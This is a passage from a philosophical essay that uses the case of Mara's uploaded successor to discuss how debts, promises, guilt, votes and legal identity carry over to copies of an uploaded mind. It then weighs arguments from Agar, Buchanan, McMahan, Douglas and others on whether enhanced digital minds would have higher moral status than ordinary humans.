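A financial debt can outlast the borrower. If the upload killed Mara, her estate must repay Theo 40,000 dollars before her heirs receive anything. The successor therefore cannot claim her savings as Mara and then refuse to repay Theo by saying it is someone else.

Identity matters more if the estate cannot cover the debt. Suppose Mara left only 10,000 dollars. An heir would not normally have to pay the other 30,000 from her own earnings, but Mara would have. Whether the successor must pay depends on whether it is in the borrower's position or an heir's. On Shoemaker's account, it could be in the borrower's position without being Mara, since on its first day it has all the values and intentions with which she took the loan.

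In the second-copy case there are two emulations, A and B, with equal claims to be in that position. There are three obvious rules.

| Rule | Theo receives, if both can pay | Theo receives, if the laboratory deletes B before it pays | Whom the rule wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy owes 40,000 dollars | 80,000 | 40,000 | The copies, who together repay one loan twice |
| Each copy owes 20,000 dollars | 40,000 | 20,000 | Theo, who loses money when a copy disappears |
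| The copies are jointly liable for 40,000 dollars | 40,000 | 40,000 | Possibly A, who has to pay B's half |

Copies A and B each remember promising to repay the whole loan, and each can be fully answerable for it without Theo being entitled to collect it twice. Once he has back the 40,000 dollars he lent, neither copy owes him anything. Shoemaker treats responsibility for joint action similarly. If five people rob a bank together, he thinks each is as responsible as a lone robber would be, but he denies that there is five times as much responsibility in total.

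Splitting the debt is fair between the copies but makes Theo bear a risk he never accepted. It would also let a debtor escape repayment by being copied many times. If the laboratory made 40,000 copies of Mara, each would owe Theo one dollar, and he would have to find them all.

Under joint liability, Theo can demand the full amount from either copy, and whichever pays can recover half from the other. This is the best of the three rules, but it can still be hard on A if B has vanished, especially if A received only half of Mara's savings. The copies can largely avoid the problem by repaying Theo before they divide the money. If Mara had 60,000 dollars, Theo gets his 40,000 and A and B get 10,000 each. If the laboratory started B without Mara's permission, it should cover any loss that A suffers as a result.

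Theo would be owed the same amount even if neither copy were Mara, because her estate would have to repay him once. For this loan, the dispute about identity affects who has to pay when Mara's money runs out, but not how much Theo can claim.

### Property, marriage, guilt and the vote

Copying does not create more property either. If Theo had been the borrower, A and B could not each have collected 40,000 dollars from him. An equal division seems fair if both copies start at the same time, although they would have to sell or share a house. If the scan leaves the original Mara alive, most people would probably let her keep everything, as Chalmers suggested in the case of BioDave. The emulation would then start with no money, even though it would remember earning it.

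Some rights and responsibilities are easier for copies to share. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that related copies of an AI could have collective rights and responsibilities, for example in intellectual property or reputation. They point out that we already hold people responsible for what they did long ago, and that two copies could be more closely related than a person is to her distant past self. Shared responsibility is plausible for what Mara did before the scan, but less so for what A does afterwards. If A defrauds a client, B is not guilty of the fraud, though people have some reason to trust B less because the two had the same character until recently.

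Marriage cannot pass to a successor under the same rules as money. *Persons in Prospect* quotes Parfit's story of a man who is about to die and talks by videophone to his replica on Mars. The replica loves the man's wife, and promises to care for his children and finish his book. Parfit thinks this is about as good for the man as ordinary survival, but it does not follow that his wife must accept the replica as her husband.

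Parfit argues that ordinary love would survive in a world where machines often replaced people with replicas, as long as each person had only one replica at a time. Love would still be for a particular individual with whom the lover had a shared history. Mara's husband, Daniel, might therefore love a single successor just as he loved her. If there are two, he could love both at first, but he will soon have a different history with each. Treating both as his wives would impose a second spouse on him, and he can hardly be half married to each. Each successor therefore needs his fresh consent. Even a single successor probably does, since he did not agree to spend his life with a computer program. Shoemaker's example of the injured wife helps little here, because her body survived the break in her psychology, whereas Mara's psychology has continued without her body.

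Guilt also differs from debt in that copies need not share the punishment. Suppose Mara hit a cyclist with her car when she was 20 and drove away, and that the proper sentence is four years in prison. Giving A and B two years each would be odd, just as it would be odd to halve a robber's sentence because he had a partner. If both are responsible for the crime, each can deserve the full four years, even though this means eight years of punishment for one offence. Letting B off because A had gone to prison would allow any criminal to make a copy to serve the sentence. Compensation for the cyclist is more like the loan, and the copies should pay it only once.

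This assumes that A and B deserve punishment at all. Parfit discusses a man who divides into two people, Lefty and Righty. Someone who believes that identity is a further fact could say that if the man is Righty, only Righty deserves punishment for the man's crimes. If there is no such fact, Parfit thinks it is defensible to claim either that nobody deserves punishment or that psychological continuity is enough to deserve it, in which case both men do. He knew of no argument that settled the matter. Whether to lock up a dangerous copy to protect the public is a separate question, because it depends on what that copy is like now.

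The 32 years since the accident might also count in the copies' favour. Parfit imagines a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses at 90 that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was 20, and suggests that this man may no longer deserve punishment. He compares a criminal's later self to an accomplice. An accomplice deserves more or less punishment depending on how closely he was involved in the crime, and Parfit thinks people similarly deserve less as their psychological connections to the criminal weaken. If he is right, this would have applied to Mara even if she had never gone to the laboratory.

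Voting rights are different again, because other citizens have a stake in how many votes there are. If every copy of Mara had a vote, a rich candidate could win an election by copying herself. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes duplicates of herself might have to share her voting power with them, so A and B would have half a vote each. In later work, they say that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, we must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds.

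Sharing the vote protects other voters, but it may wrong the copies. Parents do not give up part of their vote when a child turns 18. After A and B have lived apart for years, they are two people who must both obey the law. Restricting copying in advance would avoid this unfairness, because nobody would need a reduced vote. Alternatively, each copy could get a full vote after a waiting period, as children do. The period would have to be measured in calendar years, because a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 18 subjective years in less than a week.

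### Whose week counts

The promise to telephone Theo every week raises the same question about whose clock to use. If a week is measured in Theo's time, the successor waits about 19 subjective years between calls. If it is measured in the successor's time, the successor would have to call every ten minutes of Theo's time, and ten-minute calls would keep Theo on the phone continuously.

Mara promised Theo weekly calls, and the weeks should be counted as Theo experiences them, because that is what both of them understood at the time. Keeping the promise this way need not be a great burden, because the successor can slow down to human speed while they talk.

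Theo's calendar is the better choice for the loan too. Suppose he had charged 5 per cent simple interest a year. After one calendar year, the successor would owe him 2,000 dollars in interest by the calendar and 2 million dollars by its own clock. But if the law gave lenders six years to sue for unpaid debts, and counted those years at the successor's speed, Theo would lose his right to sue in just over two days. Using the successor's clock could therefore seriously harm either party. Subjective time may be the right measure of how long a prison sentence feels, but two parties need a shared clock to determine when a payment is due, and the calendar is the obvious one.

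### Whether time or change can end a promise

After one calendar year, the successor has made only 52 calls but has lived for a thousand subjective years. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, asks whether someone who is only weakly connected psychologically to the person who made a promise starts with "a clean slate". He thinks yes is easier to defend if personal identity consists in such connections. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines immortal people whose direct connections last only about 500 years, and suggests that they could think of their lives as a series of selves. If the successor's memory and character changed at that rate in subjective time, it would be a new self within six calendar months, and Theo might already have lost his claim.

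Parfit points out that a change in the person who receives a promise also matters. In his example, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

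Normally someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it, provided the recipient is thinking clearly. Yet Parfit finds it plausible that the wife should feel bound. She made her promise to the young man she loved, and the middle-aged man cannot release her on the young man's behalf. Mara could make a similar arrangement with Theo by asking him, before the upload, to promise never to excuse her successor from the calls, whatever it says. If the successor later asks to stop, Theo may feel that agreeing would betray his sister.

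In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) argues that the example conflicts with a principle Parfit himself finds plausible, that people can bind only themselves, and so only their present selves. The young Russian gives away land that his later self would inherit, which amounts to binding someone else. The same problem arises for Mara. If the successor is a new self, her promise never bound it to call Theo, however carefully she worded the promise.

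Beck adds that the wife has also had about 20 years in which to change. If she too is a new self, she is no longer bound by her promise. She may not even be married, because her wedding vows were also promises. Beck concludes that, on Parfit's view, nobody could sincerely make a long-term promise. This conclusion is too strong if connectedness is a matter of degree, as Parfit holds, because a promise might then weaken over 20 years without lapsing. Beck recognises this, but replies that the husband also keeps some connection to his younger self, and so some right to release her. It is then unclear how much of her obligation remains.

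Parfit offers another possible answer in his 1973 paper. He says it may make sense to think that we inherit our parents' commitments, and that if it does, later selves could inherit commitments too. Mara's promise could then pass to the successor even if she had no power to bind it directly. But, as Parfit says, most of us do not think that children are bound by their parents' commitments.

I would not write off the loan on these grounds, however many subjective years have passed.

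That would be Theo's reply, and it is a good one. He lent the money on the understanding that Mara would repay it however her life changed, and only a year has passed for him. Mara also chose to let the engineers speed her up. If that could cancel a debt, anyone who could afford the procedure could quickly escape their debts. Parfit allows that what someone deserves can depend on what caused their character to change, and the cause seems to matter here too.

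The promise to telephone is more fragile, because Theo wanted to hear from his sister. If nothing distinctive of Mara remained after a thousand subjective years, a call from the successor might no longer be what she had promised. The promise would then be impossible to keep, but it would not have expired. The successor should at least tell Theo this, rather than imitate Mara's voice every week to spare his feelings.

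### The legal position of an upload

No legal system is known to have settled whether an uploaded person would keep her legal identity, and no court has had to decide, because nobody has uploaded a human being. The existing proposals are few and tentative. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an emulation could count as the survival of the person emulated, and that the law might have to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. They offer these ideas for discussion and do not officially endorse them.

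In *The Use of "Uploaded Mind" Personality Constructs for Declarations of Intent*, a master's thesis on Finnish law, Kauppi (2021) considers the narrower question of whether a living person could use an emulation of her own mind to enter into legal agreements while she was unavailable. Kauppi concludes that she could, unless the agreement required a physical document, a physical signature or witnesses. He finds that European data protection rules are the only ones that directly regulate such a system, and that its use of artificial intelligence does not change its legal treatment. On this analysis, the emulation is a tool for expressing its user's intentions, somewhat like a power of attorney, though its answers are not fixed in advance. Such a tool might help Mara make agreements while she was alive, but it would not make the successor a party to any agreement in its own right.

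João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin, in JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), use the television comedy *Upload* to show how the law could deny personhood to uploads even if they were as conscious and creative as living people. In the series, a company owns everything its uploads create, and a dying man accepts its terms of service on a hospital trolley. The law that Marinotti and Lubin describe has some precedents for this. The United States Copyright Office registers only works by human beings. In 2020, a court in Shenzhen decided that stories written by an AI system could be copyrighted, and gave the rights to Tencent, which had created the system. If courts treated the successor the same way, its history of Mara's family would belong to the laboratory.

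Marinotti and Lubin warn against campaigning for a right to be uploaded before securing the rights of people who have been uploaded. Mara would have reason to heed that warning before signing anything. If a court declared her dead and treated the successor as software, her savings would go to her heirs and the successor could own nothing. Theo could still recover his 40,000 dollars from her estate if it was large enough, but no court would order the laboratory to have the successor call him every week.

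## Whether greater capacity brings higher moral status

Suppose the courts treat the successor as a person with all the rights Mara had. Theo may then worry that it counts for more than he does. Most people think humans have a higher moral status than dogs because of what humans can think and do. The enlarged successor far surpasses Theo in both respects, so the same reasoning might place it above him. It would then be a post-person, and others might be permitted to sacrifice him for its sake, contrary to premise 4.

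### Scales and thresholds

On a scalar account of moral status, the more a being has of the capacity that status depends on, the higher its status. On a threshold account, a being needs only a certain amount of that capacity, and having more does not raise its status further.

Scalar accounts, on which moral status rises with mental capacity, have an unwelcome result even without enhancement. If status rose with reasoning ability, a brilliant lawyer would have a higher status than a person of average ability, who would have a higher status than someone who reasons less well. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, describes an account on which people's protection from being sacrificed is proportionate to a capacity such as autonomy, and says he knows of no one who holds it.

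In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described the kind of property that a threshold account needs, which he called a range property. His example was being inside a circle. Points inside a circle lie at different distances from the centre, but all are equally inside it. Rawls based human equality on the capacity for moral personality, the ability to form a conception of one's own good and to have a sense of justice. People have this ability to different degrees, but he thought we owe justice equally to everyone who has the required minimum.

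Allen Buchanan takes a similar view of enhancement in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He favours a broadly Kantian account, on which a person is a being that can reason about what to do and take part in mutual accountability, justifying its conduct to others and asking them to justify theirs. According to what he calls the moral equality assumption, everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. Mara had those characteristics before the upload, and Theo has them now. If the engineers enhance them in the successor, it will be a more capable person with the same moral status.

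Taken literally, the moral equality assumption rules out post-persons, because a post-person would have everything sufficient for being a person and more. The assumption therefore needs support. Buchanan points out that people already differ greatly in the capacities that make them persons, yet we aren't tempted to rank them by those differences. He also asks what a higher threshold could be like. We can imagine a being that calculates faster or remembers more, but it is hard to see why that should put it in a higher moral category. Buchanan warns us not to "confuse a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence" (quoted in Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*), but he finds the idea of a higher status unconvincing until someone describes it.

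The usual terminology favours Buchanan's side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* calls the highest degree "full moral status". It mainly consists of a very stringent presumption against destroying a being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer. Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, compares the term to a fuel gauge on which humans already read "full". But philosophers chose the word "full" when humans were the most capable beings they knew of, so it is not evidence that nothing could rank higher.

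### Whether there could be a second threshold

Agar answers Buchanan with a distinction he credits to Thomas Douglas. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacity changes status. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but very large ones might. Agar illustrates the weak threshold with a language school that uses a test to sort students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Some intermediate students barely avoided the introductory class and others just missed the advanced one, yet they all belong in the same class, and a student who improves enough will still move up.

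Human equality is compatible with either kind of threshold. If every improvement within the human range counts as moderate, Theo and the brilliant lawyer have the same status even if personhood is only a weak threshold. Buchanan's best evidence therefore does not apply to the successor, which is far outside that range.

*Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) reports an objection by Stan Husi that applies particularly to strong thresholds. If someone who is only just rational enough to be a person loses a little rationality, she drops into a lower moral category, but no gain in rationality changes her status. Husi thinks this asymmetry needs a compelling justification.

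Buchanan's account of persons suggests why greater rationality might not bring higher moral status. Perhaps rationality matters to status because it allows a being to take part in a practice of making and answering claims. Someone who can make a promise, understand a complaint about breaking it and reply to that complaint is already taking part. A digital or enhanced mind may do all this better than a biological human, but that does not make it more of a participant, just as speaking well does not make a borrower more of a party to a loan.

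David DeGrazia doubts that accountability can rule out a status above persons, because it too comes in degrees. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* (Terrill, 2021) describes his post-persons as impartial whenever they should be, correct in their judgments under stress, hardly ever weak-willed and able to work out the consequences of their choices. Humans are much less reliable. A well-trained dog is also slightly accountable, since we can expect it not to bite the guests, but we do not conclude that it has the status of a person. If a large enough difference in accountability puts Theo above the dog, a similar difference might put the successor above Theo. DeGrazia concludes only that those who accept a threshold between animals and persons should also accept the possibility of a second one above persons.

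Unlike the dog, Theo can understand an objection to his conduct, even when he goes on to act wrongly. The dog has learned not to bite, but nobody can explain to it why biting is wrong or hear its side. Theo is unreliable, but we do not think careless people have a lower moral status than careful ones. A defender of Buchanan can say that Theo differs from the dog in kind and from the successor only in degree.

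Shelly Kagan defends a more hierarchical view in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He argues that a being's status depends on how developed its psychological capacities are, and that the same benefit or harm counts for more when it happens to a being of higher status. He accepts that there could be superior beings whose interests would count for more than ours. For practical purposes he favours a few broad levels, because nobody could work out every individual's exact rank. Under this system Theo would not rank below the lawyer, but he would still rank below the successor, because the difference between Theo and the successor is too large to overlook. The system also makes human equality seem like a useful simplification, and many of Kagan's readers will think it is more than that.

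### Degrees of inviolability

Inviolability poses another difficulty for the idea of post-persons. If nobody may ever sacrifice a person for the benefit of others, it is hard to see how any being could have better protection. McMahan replies that hardly anyone believes in such an absolute prohibition, since most people think it permissible to kill one innocent person if that is the only way to prevent the murder of a very large number. He adds that absolute prohibitions are arbitrary at their boundaries. If torture were absolutely forbidden, the mildest act of torture would be wrong even if it prevented a catastrophe, while a trivially less bad act that fell just short of torture could be justified.

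McMahan concludes that everyone is violable to some degree, though ordinary adults are only very slightly so. This leaves room for beings that are even less violable. He imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and illustrates their higher status with invented figures.

| Victim | Those who would be saved | How many must be saved to justify the killing |
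|---|---|---|
| One ordinary person | Ordinary people | About 1,000 |
| One ordinary person | Supra-persons | Perhaps 950 or 900 |
| One supra-person | Ordinary people | Perhaps 1,100 or 2,000 |

The figures show that higher status is a coherent idea. They are weaker evidence that supra-persons would have it, because McMahan also supposes that supra-persons live much longer and have a greater capacity for well-being. They would therefore lose more by dying, which might explain the figures without any difference in status. To test for status alone, we have to imagine a supra-person and an ordinary person who both have ten years left and would benefit equally from them. It is then far from obvious that killing the supra-person would need a stronger justification. We would not say that killing a great physicist needs a stronger justification than killing a waiter who has the same years to lose.

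McMahan partly agrees with Buchanan that having more of our present capacities would not be enough for a higher status. But he thinks that enhancing several capacities together could produce new ones, just as self-consciousness seems to have developed from capacities found in animals. Many people believe that free will sets humans above animals. Many philosophers doubt that humans have free will in the strong sense this belief assumes, but McMahan suggests that supra-persons might. He also suggests that they might be able to experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which would be better for moral agency than empathy is.

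These suggestions imply that most of what the engineers have done to Mara's successor is irrelevant to whether it has higher moral status. Running at 1,000 times human speed and remembering every day of its life do not give it a new kind of capacity. It would become a candidate for higher status only if the enlargement had also produced something like the abilities McMahan describes. He concedes that his speculations prove nothing, but he thinks the view that humans happen to occupy the top category, with all animals below and nothing above, is "too congenial to be true". The warning is fair, but the successor would have an equally strong interest in believing that something ranks above humans.

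The problem that severe cognitive disability poses for capacity-based accounts of status also bears on the successor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes broad agreement that most research on primates is acceptable if it could contribute significantly to human health. Yet researchers may enrol disabled people who understand no more than those primates do in potentially harmful studies only if the participants are likely to benefit, the risk of harm is negligible and their legal representatives consent. If such a person has the same status as Theo despite an enormous difference in capacity, an equally large difference between Theo and the successor might not matter. McMahan recognises this possibility, but also that the reasoning can be reversed. Anyone who finds it plausible that supra-persons would rank above us has a reason to think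 that differences in capacity do affect status, which has uncomfortable implications for disabled people.

Basing moral status on species instead might not protect Theo. McMahan points out that supra-persons might differ from us so much that they would belong to a new species, and that species could have the higher status. He finds it odd that we should need a biologist to tell us whether supra-persons have a higher status than we do.

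### From rocks, animals and persons to a fourth category

Agar argues more directly that higher statuses exist. Rocks have a moral status of zero, sentient animals have some status, and persons have more. He thinks practical reasoning is more like mathematics, where ability has no upper limit, than like English, where nobody can know more than all its speakers collectively know. Since these three categories fit into the small range of minds we have observed, he thinks it would be surprising if the unlimited range above us contained no others.

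He compares this with the search for intelligent life on other planets. That search extrapolates from one inhabited planet and his argument from three moral categories, so he considers his argument stronger. But one of his categories is things that do not count at all, which leaves only two positive cases. We also have some idea why each step matters. A sentient animal can suffer, so what happens to it can be bad for it. A person can ask for a justification and give one. Unless we can say what a fourth category would add, the number of earlier steps gives us little reason to expect another. A capacity can always improve, but it doesn't follow that status must keep rising with it.

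Agar argues that we cannot say what would be added because, if status depends on a cognitive ability, beings without that ability will typically be unable to understand it properly. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of the proof, not just repeat the conclusion. Likewise, anyone who really understood the reasoning of post-persons could do some of it, however clumsily, and would therefore be one of them.

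This explanation requires more understanding than we need, because we can see why an ability might matter morally without having it ourselves. A man deaf from birth can understand what hearing does for other people and why it would be wrong to destroy it, even though he does not know what a violin sounds like. *The Perils of Post-Persons* (Sparrow, 2012) argues that post-persons are easier to imagine than Agar suggests. They might be telepathic, live for hundreds of centuries or enjoy pleasures that we cannot picture, and so have interests that no human has. It remains unclear whether these abilities would raise a being's moral status or only give it more to lose.

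Schwitzgebel leaves room for a status we could not describe, but he does not claim that it is likely. Sea turtles can feel pleasure and pain but cannot follow ethical norms, and humans can do both. Some future being might have a further property that we could no more understand than a sea turtle could understand cryptocurrency. Someone who thinks that status depends on only one thing, such as the capacity for pleasure, can dismiss this possibility, but someone who thinks it has several grounds has no clear reason to believe that humans possess them all. This is a good reason not to rule out higher statuses, but it gives Theo no reason to think that any particular mind has one. If the successor told Theo to give up his house because it had acquired a property he could not understand, he could reasonably ask for better evidence.

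### What a higher status would permit

If the successor is a post-person, ordinary humans would be the preferred victims in what Agar calls supreme emergencies, in which killing a few prevents a catastrophe for many. McMahan's figures concern these cases. Agar's example is sacrificing a few workers to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. Ordinary humans would lose little if such emergencies stayed rare, and Agar allows that they might feel adequately compensated by the benefits of living alongside more capable minds.

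Agar is more worried about supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice secures a great benefit instead of preventing a great harm. Researchers today may not kill a healthy volunteer to pursue a medical breakthrough, but they do kill monkeys in search of treatments for human diseases. Agar thinks post-persons might similarly be permitted to experiment on ordinary humans, who would be useful models because post-persons descended from them. They might also find uses for human bodies that we cannot foresee. Ray Kurzweil predicts that enhanced minds will spread through the universe and turn all its matter and energy into a medium for thought, and Agar points out that this could include the matter in our brains.

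In Agar's scenario, post-persons treat ordinary humans exactly as morality requires, but morality would require less than it does now. His argument depends on why persons may not now be sacrificed for the benefit of other persons. One explanation is that they have practical reason. Ordinary humans would still have it after post-persons arrived, so they would keep their protection. The other explanation is that persons have the highest status of all those involved. In that case, ordinary humans would lose their protection whenever a post-person stood to gain.

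Agar prefers the explanation from rank. He notes that we feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys for the sake of humans. He infers that beings of higher status generally seem to be allowed to benefit at the expense of those below them. But the explanation from practical reason fits these examples just as well, because carrots cannot feel anything and monkeys cannot ask researchers to justify themselves.

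Other examples count against Agar. Vets test vaccines on some dogs to protect other dogs, and people who accept medical research on animals generally accept this too. If having the highest status among those involved were enough to make a being inviolable, these tests would be permissible only if a human also benefited. Dog owners do benefit from the vaccine, but the trial would hardly become wrong if it were for strays. Explaining inviolability by rank also implies that monkeys had a strong protection against being sacrificed for one another until humans appeared, and then lost it in any dealings with us. A much more natural view is that they never had it. Agar has not shown that Theo, who does have this protection, has it only because nobody outranks him.

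Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in supreme emergencies. Agar replies that the difference would probably be large, because the known differences between rocks, animals and persons are all large. Similarly, a language school's advanced class is very different from its intermediate class, even if the weakest advanced student is hardly better than the best intermediate student. But this reply relies on the same short series of categories as his argument that a higher status exists.

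### Whether Theo's status would fall

The successor can have a higher status than Theo without Theo's status having fallen, just as a building loses no height when a taller one goes up across the street. McMahan says that in a world with supra-persons, all ordinary humans might keep the same degree of inviolability, which would still be greater than that of any animal.

We can use his figures to separate the possibilities. If killing the successor is justified only when it saves 2,000 lives, the successor has gained protection and Theo's is unchanged. If saving 900 supra-persons can justify killing Theo, he is slightly worse off, because others may permissibly kill him in more situations. But this is because the reasons for saving each supra-person are stronger, and his right not to be killed may be as strong as before. Saving one successor would still not justify killing him. Agar's supreme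 opportunities, however, require Theo's right to give way to benefits that could never have outweighed it before. Evidence of how impressive the successor is cannot establish this, because the claim is about Theo's right.

Terrill argues that Theo's status would fall. He starts from the Respect Model, the view that persons have a special status based on their rational capacities, and accepts Buchanan's claim that full moral status is the highest there is. He then supposes that there are post-persons, who by definition have a higher status than ordinary humans. Post-persons must therefore have full status, and ordinary humans only partial status. Terrill concludes that defenders of the Respect Model must accept this ranking, and that our present belief in our own full status is a "moral fiction".

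Terrill's conclusion follows from his assumptions, but Buchanan would not accept them together. Buchanan puts the ceiling on moral status at personhood, so for him there can be no post-persons. Terrill keeps a ceiling but moves it above personhood by supposing that post-persons exist, and he acknowledges that his definition rules out the moral equality assumption from the start. He also says that humans would have only "rudimentary" capacities relative to those of post-persons, but the arrival of post-persons would not change what humans can do. Theo would understand loans, promises and grievances as well after the first post-person appeared as he did before. If those abilities were enough to make him inviolable before, Terrill still has to explain why they would not be enough afterwards.

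Terrill does not think ordinary humans need to despair. He hopes post-persons would be better moral agents than we are, and he proposes strengthening protections now for all beings with partial moral status, in case we turn out to be among them. This would benefit many animals even if post-persons never exist.

Sparrow gives a different reason why Theo might fall below the threshold. He suspects that what counts as practical reasoning depends on the form of life of whoever is judging. We judge young children by adult standards, so we don't consider them fully accountable, even though they can give some reasons for what they do. Post-persons might likewise judge us by their own standard and find that we do not meet it. Sparrow imagines beings that live for 100,000 years and regard us as gadflies, unable to sustain a thought long enough to reason properly.

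The problem for Mara's successor would be Theo's slowness. At full speed it would wait almost seven minutes for each of his words, if he speaks about 150 words a minute. It might well lose patience and stop regarding him as someone to reason with. That would show only that it was impatient, because it could slow down, as it does for the weekly call, and find that he still had a point. Children are a poor comparison because they do not yet understand some things about promises and contracts, whereas Theo understands the loan perfectly well. Post-persons may have other agreements among themselves that he could never follow. He would have no part in those, much as most people have no part in the affairs of a mathematics department, but that would not stop his complaints about his own treatment from counting as complaints.

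Sparrow's argument is stronger if who can reason depends only on whom the most capable reasoners agree to recognise, because the line could then move. But a society that did not recognise Theo as a reasoner because it had raised its standards would be acting much as slaveholders did, and few of us think slaveholders changed the moral status of the people they enslaved.

### Whether anyone should create post-persons

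If Agar is right about supreme opportunities, Theo could not complain if a post-person sacrificed him. But Agar thinks Theo could complain about the people who created the post-person. Post-persons would be especially needy, and their needs would take precedence over ours. Nobody has a duty to create them, and if nobody does, those needs will never arise. Agar is not certain that higher status is possible or that it would harm us. But he argues, as many do about climate change, that a moderate probability of a sufficiently bad result makes the risk wrong to take.

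Agar also doubts that ordinary humans would receive enough in return. Research on rhesus monkeys has helped to develop treatments for Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey until it had treated all its human patients. He expects post-persons to treat us similarly, giving us what is left over.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that this comparison ignores Agar's own assumption that post-persons would never mistreat us, whereas humans often mistreat monkeys. A better guide to how we would fare under morally perfect post-persons is how monkeys would fare under morally perfect humans. If morality requires generous compensation for the harms we inflict on animals, monkeys might be no worse off in such a world than in one without humans.

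Douglas also argues that the harms could be outweighed even if nobody compensated the victims. He imagines a godlike observer of a world that has all our animals but no people. The observer can create people who will often have rich and fulfilling lives but will make life worse for the animals. It is not clear that creating them would be wrong. The case for creating post-persons is stronger if they begin as ordinary humans, because those humans would benefit from the change. Immunity from harm would then be gained as well as lost, since sacrificing Theo becomes slightly easier to justify while sacrificing Mara becomes harder to justify, provided that she survives as the successor.

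These gains do not answer Theo's complaint, since he bears the loss and someone else benefits. If the laboratory had killed him to give Mara a better life, nobody would think her gain was enough to justify it. Making someone liable to be killed is less serious than killing him, but it seems to need the same kind of justification. It is doubtful that we can rely on the godlike observer here, because we descend from the people in the example and have an obvious interest in approving of their creation.

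Douglas's argument is stronger against those who would ban enhancement as soon as they identify a serious risk. In *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas, 2015), he accepts that enhancing some people may make it permissible to harm others in more circumstances. For example, we exclude children from voting and run institutions that some adults cannot understand, and enhanced beings might be entitled to exclude us from their political institutions. But refusing to enhance anyone is also risky, since unenhanced humans might fail to deal with problems such as climate change. A rule against every policy that carries a serious risk could therefore forbid all the available options.

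*We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own* (Rakić 2015) lists the critics Michael Hauskeller and, more tentatively, David Wasserman as thinking that post-persons are unlikely but not undesirable. It is doubtful that wiser beings would conclude in good faith that they outranked us, since much of what we regard as moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, has consisted in giving up beliefs of that kind. It is also questionable whether creating a being is wrong because its needs would burden others. It is permissible for parents to have a child whose medical care will be very expensive for everyone else. Agar can reply that nobody has to die for that child, so much still depends on whether supreme opportunities would be permissible.

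Rakić thinks we have a duty to create post-persons, as long as they are morally enhanced. According to him, the greatest obstacle to human morality is that people often fail to do what they believe is right, as when he imagines himself grabbing the last seat on a bus ahead of a pregnant woman. His post-persons would always act on their moral beliefs. He expects them to be even more reluctant to destroy us than we are to destroy chimpanzees, and perhaps grateful to us for creating them. If they did decide to annihilate us, he argues, they would be right, because morally enhanced beings make better moral judgements than we do, which would make their decision morally superior to our wish to survive.

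This argument confuses acting on one's judgements with judging well. Closing the gap between belief and action makes a fanatic more dangerous. Even if Rakić's post-persons judged better than we do in general, they could be wrong in a particular case, and a mistake about whether to annihilate us would be serious. It is also unclear why being more virtuous should give them a higher status. A nurse who has never broken a promise deserves more admiration than a swindler, but a surgeon may not kill either of them for their organs.

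Sparrow thinks the most important question is whether post-persons would respect our rights, whatever our status. Humans exploit apes that seem to have as good a claim to be persons as many humans do, and he suspects that mistreating animals is part of how we mark ourselves as superior. This would give Theo a reason to fear the successor without showing that the successor was entitled to harm him.

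### More weight without a higher status

DeGrazia tentatively favours dropping levels of moral status altogether. Douglas (2012) explains DeGrazia's alternative, the Interests Model, in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*. On this model, all sentient beings have the same moral status, but we owe more to those with more or stronger interests. In a sinking lifeboat, we should normally save a human before a dog because the human has more to lose. The successor therefore cannot have a higher status than Theo, nor can Theo have a higher status than a dog. The successor's interests might still be so much stronger than Theo's that it would win most conflicts between them.

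Gray argues the opposite, that enhanced beings would have lower moral status than we do. He bases moral status on vulnerability, and he expects enhanced beings to be less vulnerable because they would directly control their moods and pain, perhaps through implants that stimulate particular brain cells. But someone who has learned to bear pain calmly has as strong a right to life as anyone else. If a digital mind can switch off its pain, we may have less reason to worry about hurting it but just as much reason not to delete it.

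Schwitzgebel describes a mind, which he calls a fission-fusion monster, that could claim more than one person's share without being a superior kind of person. It can split into a hundred copies whenever it likes and later merge them again, fully or partly. If each person counts equally, it is unclear whether the monster counts as one, a hundred or something in between. He thinks we might have to treat it as one person for some purposes and give it greater weight for others. If Mara's successor could do this, it might split into a hundred voters for an election and merge again afterward. In a fire, a rescuer choosing between Theo and the hundred copies would need to know whether the copies had been about to merge.

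## Whether greater capacity for well-being brings larger claims

Two beings with the same moral status can still have unequal claims. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a life-saving drug and two patients who need it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the younger patient should perhaps get it because she would benefit more, even though both have the same status. In the same way, Mara's successor might win almost any dispute with Theo over something scarce, since it would only need to gain more than Theo lost.

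### The utility monster

Utilitarians hold that we should bring about the greatest total well-being. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected that there might be "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Utilitarianism would then seem to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote.

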